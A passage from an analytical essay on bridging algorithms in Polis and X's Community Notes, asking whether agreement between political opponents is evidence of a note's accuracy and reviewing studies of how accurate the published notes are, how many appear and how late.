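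vTaiwan's representatives also treat the results as material for further work. At a workshop that Moats and Ganguly (2024) describe in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, they said that they use statements only to prompt negotiation in person, as a starting point and not an end point. If a high score made a statement the consensus, there would be nothing left to negotiate except how to carry it out.

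The makers of Polis also make more ambitious claims. Megill and colleagues write that bridging-based ranking, combined with a balanced sample, fosters legitimacy, and that publicity helps turn the results into "a formidable mandate". The Computational Democracy Project's *Introduction* to its methods guide says that Polis "both depicts and produces the public will". The word "produces" comes close to the definition reading, but it can also mean, more modestly, that Polis influences opinion. Participants may see results while they are still voting, and Small and colleagues hoped that showing people their common ground would help to break deadlocks. A poll that changes opinions can still measure them, although it no longer shows what people thought beforehand. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* says that observers have "reasonably asked" whether Polis is for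 surveying a population or for developing consensus, and leaves the question open.

Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects to the word "consensus". She argues that the developers have turned consensus from something people achieve through discussion into a pattern that a computer finds. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in the Netherlands, told her that his group tried Polis once and gave it up because the winning statements had no substantive connection. This is a good reason not to call a list of popular statements an agreement, since nobody voted on the list as a whole, but it doesn't make any single statement's agreement rate wrong.

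The questions that voters answer also support the measurement reading. A person who clicks "agree" under "I feel that drivers should have liability insurance" knows better than anyone else whether they agree, whereas a Community Notes rater can be wrong about whether a note helps readers. Megill and colleagues wanted to use the Birdwatch algorithm for public deliberation but recognised that its questions about whether and how a post is misleading might not suit that purpose. Different questions would have changed what the score was about, even with the same arithmetic. Polis participants can also vote on factual claims, such as whether Uber drivers are safer, but GAC then estimates how widely each group believes the claim.

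Like a survey, Polis also keeps dissenters in its results. It removes people only for casting too few votes, whereas Community Notes removes raters who disagree too often with its provisional verdicts. Someone who rejects every popular statement on Polis keeps their full weight, and if enough others vote the same way, they may be placed in a group together.

Polis's practice therefore supports the measurement reading, but what Polis measures depends partly on its designers' choices. Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no collective will independent of the procedures that represent it, and that the results of such procedures should guide decisions without dictating them. Their argument is most plausible for Polis's group boundaries and its rule of multiplying the groups' agreement rates, which designers choose and have to defend. Once those are set, the share of each group that accepts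 a statement is a fact that Polis can estimate well or badly. A larger or more representative vote could show that the estimate for compulsory insurance was wrong, but a study showing that the insurance rarely pays out would matter to the estimate only if participants heard about it and changed their minds.

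## Why would agreement between opponents be evidence of quality?

People tend to approve of notes that suit their own side. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier research on Community Notes, which found that contributors tended to rate notes by political allies as helpful and notes by opponents as not helpful. If a rater would approve of a note whether or not it was accurate, her approval is poor evidence of accuracy. An opponent's approval is harder to attribute to partisanship, and the argument that agreement between opponents is evidence of quality depends on this difference.

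### What one approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on the difference. For a single approval it is:

odds of accuracy after = odds before × P(approves | accurate) / P(approves | inaccurate)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes it more probable that the note is accurate, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. As Boaz Miller reports in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the same test to experts. In Goldman's view, a second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

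Suppose a note favours the left. In this invented but plausible example, a left-wing rater approves the note with probability 0.95 if it is accurate and 0.80 if it is not, while a right-wing rater approves it with probability 0.40 if it is accurate and 0.10 if it is not. Left-wing approval is therefore about 1.19 times as likely when the note is accurate as when it is not, and right-wing approval is 4 times as likely. If the note was as likely to be accurate as not before it was rated, one left-wing approval raises the probability that it is accurate to 54%, and one right-wing approval raises it to 80%. If left-wing raters judge independently, it takes about eight of their approvals to match one from a right-wing rater, since 1.19 to the eighth power is roughly 4.

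A friend's approval is weak evidence because she approves of 80% of inaccurate notes. Even if she approved of every accurate note, her approval would multiply the odds that a note is accurate by at most 1/0.80, or 1.25. Her rejection is stronger evidence. She rejects 5% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones, so her rejection divides the odds by 4. An opponent's rejection lowers the odds less, multiplying them by 0.67, because he rejects most notes from the other side anyway.

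When one friend and one opponent both approve a note, the combined likelihood ratio is 4.75, which multiplies the odds that the note is accurate. On a topic where only one note in ten is accurate, their approval would raise the probability of accuracy from 10% to about 35%.

The table applies the invented numbers to the ten-rater examples used earlier to explain the algorithm, again assuming independent votes. Community Notes itself does not calculate likelihood ratios.

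| Ratings | Note intercept | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 friends approve | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| 9 friends and 1 opponent approve | 0.36 | 19 |
| 8 friends and 2 opponents approve | 0.41 | 63 |
| 5 friends and 5 opponents approve | 0.43 | 2,400 |
| 5 friends approve, 5 opponents reject | 0 | 0.31 |

Both columns put the notes in the same order, which somewhat supports using the intercept as a sign of accuracy. But the intercept hardly changes between two approving opponents and five, while the ratio grows almost fortyfold. The figure of 2,400 is not credible, though, because it assumes that the five opponents judge independently, and people on the same side seldom do.

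### Why a crowd of friends adds so little

The classic argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct regardless of the vote. If each voter is independently right with the same probability, and that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. On these assumptions, the majority of a large faction would almost always judge a note correctly.

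The argument is weakest where it assumes that voters' errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. People who never speak to each other still see the same evidence, use the same concepts and even sit in the same hot room, and these common causes make their errors coincide. Votes can be treated as independent once the common causes are held fixed, but some of those causes, such as a convincing liar in the witness box, will mislead most voters, who are then no longer right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore favour a weaker theorem, in which adding voters helps only up to a limit. If the shared evidence supports the right answer in 70% of cases and the wrong one in the rest, even an enormous majority will be right only 70% of the time.

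Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 how much correlation a majority can tolerate. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his result for n voters with average competence p:

P(majority is right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²), where d = n(p − ½)

Here σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Positive correlations between votes increase it. For 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the theorem guarantees at least an 81% chance that the majority is right if their votes are uncorrelated. If every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.25, the guaranteed minimum drops to 14%, though the true probability can be much higher.

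In an older model, voters follow an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if each voter copies the leader with probability π, and everyone including the leader is equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0.25 therefore means that each voter copies the leader half the time. If each person alone would be right 60% of the time, each of the 101 voters is right with probability 0.80 when the leader is right and 0.30 when the leader is wrong. The majority nearly always agrees with the leader, so it is right about 60% of the time, no better than one person.

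Influence is sometimes less damaging. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) models voters who copy one another and a few who never change their minds. If three of the stubborn voters are right and two are wrong, a single voter is right 60% of the time, and the majority's accuracy levels off at about 69% as the group grows.

Copying also lowers the likelihood ratio. Ten independent friends who all approve have a combined ratio of 5.6. If each of them copies a like-minded commentator half the time, the ratio falls to about 2.6, which is less than the ratio from one opponent's approval. Opponents copy each other too, so the second opponent adds less than the first. A rater from the other side is valuable because he is influenced in the opposite direction. Arrhenius and Markström note that negative correlations between votes improve Ladha's guarantee.

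### When the argument works

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a note that shows the argument at its strongest. A user with more than two million followers had hinted in a post that COVID-19 vaccines caused a rise in early-onset cancer. The note's writer replied that the study in question covered the years up to 2019, before the vaccines existed. A vaccine sceptic can check that date and accept it without giving up any wider view.

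Approval of this note is informative because raters on both sides have some ability to tell whether it is accurate, and their biases about it pull in opposite directions. The people the algorithm treats as opponents also do disagree about vaccines, and they say what they think. If any of these four conditions fails, agreement can lose its value as evidence or even count against the note.

### When only one side can tell

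Suppose a party's leaders have wrongly blamed saboteurs for the failure of a dam, and their supporters no longer trust the engineers who investigated it. A note summarises the engineers' findings correctly. The supporters approve of 5% of notes like this, whether or not they are accurate, so their votes have a likelihood ratio of 1 and carry no information. All the evidence comes from raters on the side the note favours, who approve of 95% of accurate notes about the dam and 20% of inaccurate ones, giving their approval a likelihood ratio of 4.75.

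Community Notes would discard that evidence. If five raters from one side approve a note and five from the other reject it, the note gets an intercept of 0. A partisan jab with no factual basis could get the same ten ratings, so the ratings alone don't show which side is better informed.

This failure keeps accurate notes hidden, but doesn't by itself publish false ones. It matters most where one side has been misled, which is also where a correction would be most useful. A 2024 Center for Countering Digital Hate report found that 74% of accurate notes debunking election misinformation did not win enough agreement to appear. Rejection by the misled side could explain part of that figure, though some of the notes may have had too few ratings. Either way, the fact that a note didn't pass is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

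### When both sides are wrong

Errors shared by both sides are more dangerous because the algorithm publishes them. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Suppose raters in 1980 had judged notes about ulcers, and both left-wing and right-wing raters had approved 90% of notes blaming acid and 20% of notes blaming bacteria. An approval would then be only 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, times as likely for a correct note, which blamed bacteria, as for a wrong one, so agreement would count against the note. Nobody at the time could have known this from the votes. The raters' political differences would not have prevented the error, since both sides relied on the same doctors.

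Miller uses the ulcer case in a dispute between two other philosophers. Miriam Solomon argued in 2001 that different biases can happen to favour the same conclusion. Aviezer Tucker rejected that idea in 2003, arguing that when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, and no common interest or bias accounts for it, shared knowledge is the best explanation. In Miller's account, three separate causes worked against the bacterial theory of ulcers: an influential 1954 paper seemed to refute it, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned money from patented antacids that patients had to keep taking. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

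Tucker thought it unlikely that many different biases would converge. Miller answers that this is true mainly of unanimity. If 100 people are each 95% likely to hold a belief, all 100 will hold it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will hold it about 97% of the time. Neither Community Notes nor Polis requires unanimity. Ovadya and Thorburn worried that left and right might share a prejudice against a minority. Such a prejudice could also be widespread without being unanimous, and the people best placed to object may be too few to affect the score.

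### When the groups divide on something else

The Community Notes algorithm identifies opponents from one dimension of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, tested whether one is enough by refitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two polarity factors for each rater and note. On a slightly later dataset, the typical error in predicting ratings the model had not seen fell from 0.309 with one factor to 0.290 with two, and a third factor reduced it by less than 0.001. Wojcik and colleagues had found little gain from a second factor, but they had far less data.

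Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the main factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They showed that raters' positions on these factors, learned from eight other topics, helped predict how the same people would rate notes on COVID and Ukraine, and that the second factor contributed more to this than the first. This is good evidence that the second factor captures a viewpoint that carries over between topics, but that viewpoint might not be trust in institutions.

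If agreement between opponents is evidence of quality, it is weaker evidence when they share a bias on the topic. For example, a left-wing rater and a right-wing rater might both distrust health agencies and both approve of a note that falsely says a vaccine was never tested. The algorithm treats their agreement as a bridge, but their biases on vaccines point the same way, so the second approval adds little evidence. Agreement between a centrist who trusts the agencies and a centrist who doesn't would be much better evidence, but a model that places raters on a single left-right line would not classify them as opponents.

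In practice, widespread disagreement about trust seems to keep most such notes from appearing. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the second factor and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Raters who reject a note lower its intercept even if the model cannot represent their reason. This protection depends on enough of those raters rating the note. It also hides notes that might be accurate, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish more of them.

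### When votes are not honest

An opponent's approval is informative only if he would have withheld it from a worse note. Suppose he judges notes honestly half the time and otherwise tries to match the expected verdict, approving 90% of notes whether or not they are accurate. He then approves 65% of accurate notes and 50% of inaccurate ones, so the ratio between the two rates drops from 4 to 1.3, barely better than a friend's. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that minority raters drift towards the majority, which would have this effect if the drift comes from guessing.

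Coordinated raters can do more harm. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, bad raters who made up just 5–20% of the total could completely degrade the algorithm's results, depending on how polarized the other raters were.

The same doubt applies to rejections. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines notes that appeared and later disappeared, and finds that their estimated helpfulness rises substantially if the algorithm ignores raters whose viewpoints differ from the note's. The change in score is the same whether those raters caught poor notes that raters who shared the note's viewpoint had let through, or voted against the other side.

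### How much of a knowledge test is bridging?

Miller asks for more than a favourable likelihood ratio. He argues that an outsider with no other way to check a claim may infer it from a consensus only if knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He gives three conditions, each a matter of degree: the members share standards of evidence and an understanding of what they are agreeing about, which he calls social calibration; varied lines of evidence appear to support the same conclusion; and the group is socially diverse.

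He defends the need for diversity with an imagined case. Several kinds of study all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund every one. Although the evidence looked varied, the companies' common interest now explains the agreement better than the researchers' knowledge does.

Bridging supplies some of the diversity, along whatever division the algorithm has found, but it doesn't test whether raters relied on different evidence. If two opponents open the same link and believe it, they have relied on one source, yet their ratings look the same as those of two people who checked separately. Miller argues similarly against Goldman that when two people form a belief in exactly the same way, the second adds no further support for it, even if they have never met.

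Social calibration fails when people agree on words that they understand differently. Miller's example is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where, on one account, delegates could endorse terms such as "women's empowerment" because nobody fixed their meaning. Such vagueness doesn't seem to be an easy way to win over both groups and so raise a bridging score, at least in four sets of Polis data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found either no correlation or a negative one between a statement's ambiguity and its agreement across groups in those data. Voters may still have read the winning statements differently, though.

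Miller also accepts that agreement among strangers in a survey, each with their own reasons, does not amount to knowledge. Raters who never discuss a note resemble those strangers, so a verdict of "helpful" would probably fall short of his standard. The verdict can still be evidence of accuracy if accurate notes are more likely to receive it than inaccurate ones.

### Corrections that persuade

Peng and Grimmelmann defend bridging for a different reason. They consider it necessary in a polarized setting for effective counterspeech, which means answering false speech with more speech. When one group tends to believe a false post and another tends to doubt it, a reply that only the believers like probably repeats the falsehood. A reply that only the doubters like probably corrects it but will not change the believers' minds. A reply that both groups like is likely to correct the falsehood and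 persuade the believers.

This model treats the doubters' approval as the sign that a reply is correct and the believers' approval as the sign that it persuades, but the likelihood ratios suggest that the believers' approval is also the stronger evidence of accuracy, provided that they can tell a good correction from a bad one. The doubters favour any reply that attacks the post, so their approval is weak evidence that the reply is accurate.

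The model also assumes that the post is false. If the post is true, a reply that wins over both groups may be misleading. Peng and Grimmelmann's argument therefore supports using bridging to choose among replies to posts already known to be false, but gives less reason to trust it to show that a post is false.

### Broad appeal or truth?

A sceptic could object that these votes show only what appeals to people. A polite tone, a familiar source or a trivial point may win over opponents as easily as accuracy does. Community Notes raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which is broader than whether it is true.

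Opponents' approval can be evidence that a note is accurate even if other qualities, such as a polite tone, also affect it. Suppose a polite tone raises their approval from 40% to 60% for accurate notes and from 10% to 30% for inaccurate ones. With the polite tone, they are twice as likely to approve of an accurate note as an inaccurate one, down from four times, so their approval is still evidence of accuracy, though weaker. Politeness would make approval useless as evidence only if opponents approved of polite inaccurate notes as often as polite accurate ones.

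The reply refutes the claim that broad appeal can never be evidence of truth, but it doesn't establish that the real ratio is 4, or even above 1. Ratings show how often opponents approve of notes, but not how often they approve of accurate ones, and reweighting the ratings can't change that. Someone has to check the notes against other evidence, which is possible for the date of a flood but much harder for a moral rule.

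## How accurate are the verdicts of Community Notes?

Several research teams have checked notes against something other than ratings. Two rates matter: the share of displayed notes that are accurate, and the share of accurate notes that are displayed. If users wrote 1,000 accurate notes and X showed ten of them and no inaccurate ones, every displayed note would be accurate, but 99% of the corrections would be missing. Wojcik and colleagues accepted missing some corrections in order to show fewer bad notes, so the system should do better on the first rate than on the second.

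The teams also used different standards of accuracy, and a note can meet one and fail another. Some teams asked experts whether a note was true, while others measured whether it persuaded readers or whether it agreed with an AI system's answer.

### Experiments from the Birdwatch pilot

The earliest evidence comes from Wojcik and colleagues, who surveyed Twitter users from outside the programme in 2021 and 2022, when it was still a US pilot. Respondents in one group each saw a tweet that contributors had annotated, and a random subset also saw the note. They then said whether they agreed with a statement summarizing the tweet's main claim. A separate group saw both the tweet and the note and judged how helpful the note was.

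The December 2021 survey wave compared ranking methods, using 7,387 respondents and 38 notes. People who saw notes chosen by the new matrix factorization algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes that passed the old 84% rule. Democrats found the new algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baseline methods' notes, and Republicans about 10 points more. Republicans were still less likely to find the algorithm's notes helpful: close to half did, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

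In April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, the reduction in agreement was 26%, down from 41% in December. The drop is not surprising. The team had picked this algorithm partly because it did well in December, and that result was probably partly due to luck. They had also set a lower bar for including notes in the April survey than for showing notes to the public. The April survey included no notes chosen by the 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging beats vote-counting comes only from the December survey.

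In these experiments, less agreement with the tweet counts as better understanding. That is reasonable if the tweet was misleading, but a persuasive false note on a true tweet would have reduced agreement just as well. Although the notes reduced agreement, they made little difference to whether respondents called the tweet "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because it seems to express a larger truth.

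### Expert and AI judgements of passing notes

Allen and co-authors used a more direct standard in a 2024 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X*, they found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccination among 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023. An infectious disease physician and a virologist helped them judge a random selection. About half of these notes dealt with supposed side effects and 37% with conspiracy theories.

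ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that reviewers judged 97% of the 205 notes in the sample entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and one note (0.5%) inaccurate. Only 7% cited sources of low credibility.

The 45,783 notes were probably those that X had displayed. Based on figures in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), users wrote about 365,000 notes in 2023. The 45,783 would be about an eighth of that total, which is a plausible share to have passed. If they were the displayed notes, this is the best evidence that passing notes are accurate, at least on vaccines.

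The 97% accuracy of the vaccine notes that passed is weaker evidence that bridging made them accurate. Showing that would require judging the vaccine notes that failed as well. If 97% of those were accurate too, the accuracy would be due to the people who write notes, and the ratings would have added nothing. Experts can also check claims about vaccine side effects against a large body of research, which they can't do for most claims about last night's news.

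*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for health notes. Of 634 notes that raters had found helpful, only 73% passed three tests applied in sequence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited evidence was relevant to the post and whether the note represented that evidence correctly. A smaller medical model then judged whether the note was helpful. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy.

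That would be an error both political sides could easily share. But the 27% of notes that failed were not necessarily false. A note can give the right date for a study and fail because its link leads to something else. "Correct" here also means faithful to the cited source, which may itself be wrong. Three tests in a row also compound the judges' mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejected 10% of sound notes at each stage would pass only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of a perfect set. Wu and colleagues had people check the reliability of the helpfulness judge, but even modest error rates matter over three stages. The 97% from human experts is therefore a better guide to factual accuracy, while the 73% is a reason to doubt that raters examine sources closely.

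### Notes compared with Grok's answers

Wack and Warren had a larger sample but a less certain standard. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 such questions from January and February 2026 and looked up the notes on the same posts in data from October. After excluding deleted posts and replies, they had 19,042 posts that Grok had called either true or false, of which it had called 51.4% true.

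X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and on 1.6% of those it rated true. This difference appeared in every topic, from sports to war. Notes therefore appear mainly on posts that another method also rates false, but most such posts have no note.

Of the 968 posts in the wider sample with a visible note, Grok had rated 152 as true, but the notes on those posts were not necessarily all mistaken. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify the 171 notes on these posts, and 57% of them flatly denied the central claim. Another 37% did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, added context, pointed out that it was out of date or corrected a detail. One said that "the core story is true" before correcting two smaller facts.

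When a note and Grok conflict, either could be wrong. In a sample of 600, Perplexity, an AI search engine, agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok matched professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59.3%). Some of these disagreements must come from posts that are hard to call simply true or false.

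Grok was seldom repeating the notes. Its median response time was 59 seconds, and only 5.7% of the posts that ended up with a visible note had one before someone first asked Grok about them. Grok may have influenced the notes' raters, since they could have read its answer before rating.

### Borrowed fact-checks

Part of the accuracy of notes comes from professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, classified the links in 664,000 English notes written up to January 2025. At least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among notes rated not helpful.

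*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) found the same tendency in most languages. Notes that cited fact-checkers accredited by an international network passed 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.1% for other notes. In Japanese, notes citing these fact-checkers passed 25% of the time, compared with 11% for all Japanese notes. Italian was an exception, with 6.9% for notes citing them and 8.0% overall.

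Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking. The 7% alone doesn't establish that, since most passing notes link to other sources, usually news sites or pages the writer found. But writers can use a fact-check without linking to it. Writers also depend more on fact-checkers when claims are hard to check. Notes on posts tied to a conspiracy theory or other broad narrative were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources.

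When raters on both sides approve of a note because they trust the same fact-check, their agreement adds little to the evidence the fact-check already provides for the note.

### How many notes appear, and how late

By Wack and Warren's count, users had written 3,133,544 notes by October 1, 2026, and 267,538 of them (8.5%) had the status "helpful". In about 615,000 of the notes, the writers said that a post was not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes, whatever their ratings. Among the remaining notes, 10.6% had the status "helpful".

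The rate fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. It also depends on which notes researchers count. *GitSearch* (2026) reports 3.6% for a set of about 170,000 English notes, 92% of which still needed more ratings.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared. Any study that counts the notes visible on a single day will therefore include some that X later withdraws. X has since added waiting periods meant to prevent such withdrawals.

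Notes also arrive late. For health posts, Wu and colleagues found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note, and another 7.2 hours before a note received its first verdict. On the posts that users asked Grok about in early 2026, the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which the crowd was quicker than experts in fewer than 6% of cases.

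*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes grew 1.59-fold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. AI systems now write many of the notes, but people still have to rate them. Newer notes have also had less time to collect ratings, which may explain some of the decline in ratings per note.

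### Where the 74% comes from

The most widely repeated figure about missing notes, 74%, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024). It is a share of posts, though it is often given as the share of accurate election notes that X never showed.

The organisation, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, collected Community Notes from January 1 to August 25, 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voter". It kept the 3,192 posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total. Of these, 470 were in English and made factual claims about US elections or candidates. Researchers could match 283 of the 470 to an independent fact-check that rated the claim false or misleading. On 209 of those (74%), they found an accurate note that X was not displaying.

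To count as accurate, a note had to explain why the post was misleading, link to a relevant fact-check and agree with an independent fact-check. This standard would exclude a correct note that cited only county records but include a note that copied a mistaken fact-check.

Of the 283 posts, 20 had a visible note, 209 had an accurate note that X did not show, and the other 54 presumably had no accurate note. If all 20 visible notes were accurate, then 229 posts had an accurate note, and X did not show it on 91% of them. That is higher than the 74% calculated from all 283 posts. The researchers deliberately chose election claims, where agreement is hardest to reach, so neither percentage applies to notes in general.

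A shortage of ratings can't easily explain these failures, since each post had at least 150, although these may have been divided among several notes. In an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, The Washington Post said its own analysis also found that most accurate fact-checks proposed for political posts never appeared.

### The missing votes in Los Angeles

Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, documents a rumour from June 2026 in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). On the night after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, a screenshot seemed to show that an update of about 24,000 votes contained none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press's automatic feed had loaded some candidates' totals a minute before the others'. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. A federal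 prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration reviewed the county's records and called the rumour false.

She found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, but none of the 60 appeared publicly. NoteTracker, a university dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all of them as deadlocked.

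The eight notes that defended the rumour didn't appear either, so bridging kept a falsehood from gaining an official-looking label even as it blocked the correction. On the quality reading, the system missed 51 chances to publish something true and easy to check, while on the measurement reading it made no mistake, because raters on opposite sides did disagree. DiResta similarly suggests that Community Notes may be testing whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true.

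DiResta picked this case because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such failures happen. It does show that clear evidence and many ratings are not enough when one side has a strong reason to believe the rumour. By October she had built an AI note writer to answer election rumours, including a false story that the Texas politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still not be published.

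### Other reasons accurate notes fail

Partisan deadlock is only one reason a post may lack a visible note; another is that some claims take more work to check. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), the posts that seemed hardest to fact-check got a visible note 5.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the easiest. The difference remained after controlling for likes, reposts and the poster's follower count. The study's title suggests that raters avoid effort. Harder claims might also attract fewer or weaker notes, but under either explanation a missing note partly reflects how hard the claim is to check.

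Missing ratings can keep a helpful note from passing even when every rater is honest. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness the researchers had set, so they knew which ones should pass.

When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes. About 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The algorithm therefore works well if it has enough data.

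The researchers then copied the pattern of ratings on X, using 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, so each rater had rated less than 1% of the notes on average. The algorithm now withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. With so many ratings missing, the algorithm has trouble telling whether a note was approved for its quality or because of who happened to rate it, and in doubtful cases the heavy penalty on intercepts keeps the note's score too low for it to be shown.

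Unhelpful notes were also published in the simulation, and they made up almost 80% of published notes when the simulated notes were highly polarized. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by experts of one inaccurate note among 205 about vaccines, though a note can be accurate and still too slanted to count as helpful in the simulation. The simulated results improved when raters concentrated on notes from the other side, as expected if ratings from opponents are more informative than ratings from allies.

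All these errors arose with honest raters. A coordinated minority can block accurate notes as well.

### Controversial topics rank low

Bridging also has trouble with divisive subjects outside X. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied what bridging would do to 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it also pushed down links about controversial topics.

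A bridging score can reward both an article's quality and its choice of subject. Suppose the best available article on abortion wins approval from 55% of one group and 45% of the other, while a careless article about a rescued dog wins 70% from both. A bridging score ranks the dog article first. The score may still rank a careful article on abortion above a dishonest one, but across subjects it mostly favors the less divisive subject. Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account if a platform wants to show a range of topics.

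The quality of a website is also a looser standard than the accuracy of an article, since reputable outlets make mistakes. Still, the result fits the evidence from X. Community Notes applies much the same threshold to a note about a doctored shark photo and a note about election fraud, though it is usually harder for the election note to reach. A lower threshold for divisive topics would increase the number of accurate notes published on them, but also the number of one-sided notes that the threshold is meant to stop.

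### Coverage on Meta's platforms

Meta publishes much less data than X, so outsiders have had to measure its programme indirectly. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Of those on Instagram, 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer and that it labels twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checking partnership did.

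Both statements can be true, because volunteers may choose different posts from professionals. A study that starts from AFP's list measures how far notes cover the claims professionals consider important, but it would miss a useful note on a post AFP never looked at.

*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes by September 2026. It compares these figures with the more than 49 million pieces of content that carried Meta's fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. The gap is largely due to design, because Meta's software copies a fact-check label to every matching post, while each copy of a post needs its own note and its own agreement among raters. The comparison therefore shows how slowly notes spread across duplicates, but it is a poor guide to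 how many separate claims each method covers.

In the month before the November 2026 midterm elections, about 240 notes a day passed on Meta's platforms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 of them and found that about a quarter dealt with US politics. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. But many notes offered unnecessary context or opinions and checked no facts. Raters on both sides can find such a note helpful, even though it may contain no claim that an accuracy study could test.

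### What a pass or a failure is worth

Wack and Warren's figures help to separate the contribution of raters from that of note writers. Writers had written notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Among the posts with such notes, raters approved at least one on 27.5% of those judged false and 15.5% of those judged true. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers of posts.

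| Posts with a clear verdict from Grok | Judged false | Judged true | Share judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,257 | 9,785 | 49% |
| Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | 2,350 | 980 | 71% |
| Such a note appeared | 650 | 150 | 81% |
| Such a note existed but none appeared | 1,700 | 830 | 67% |

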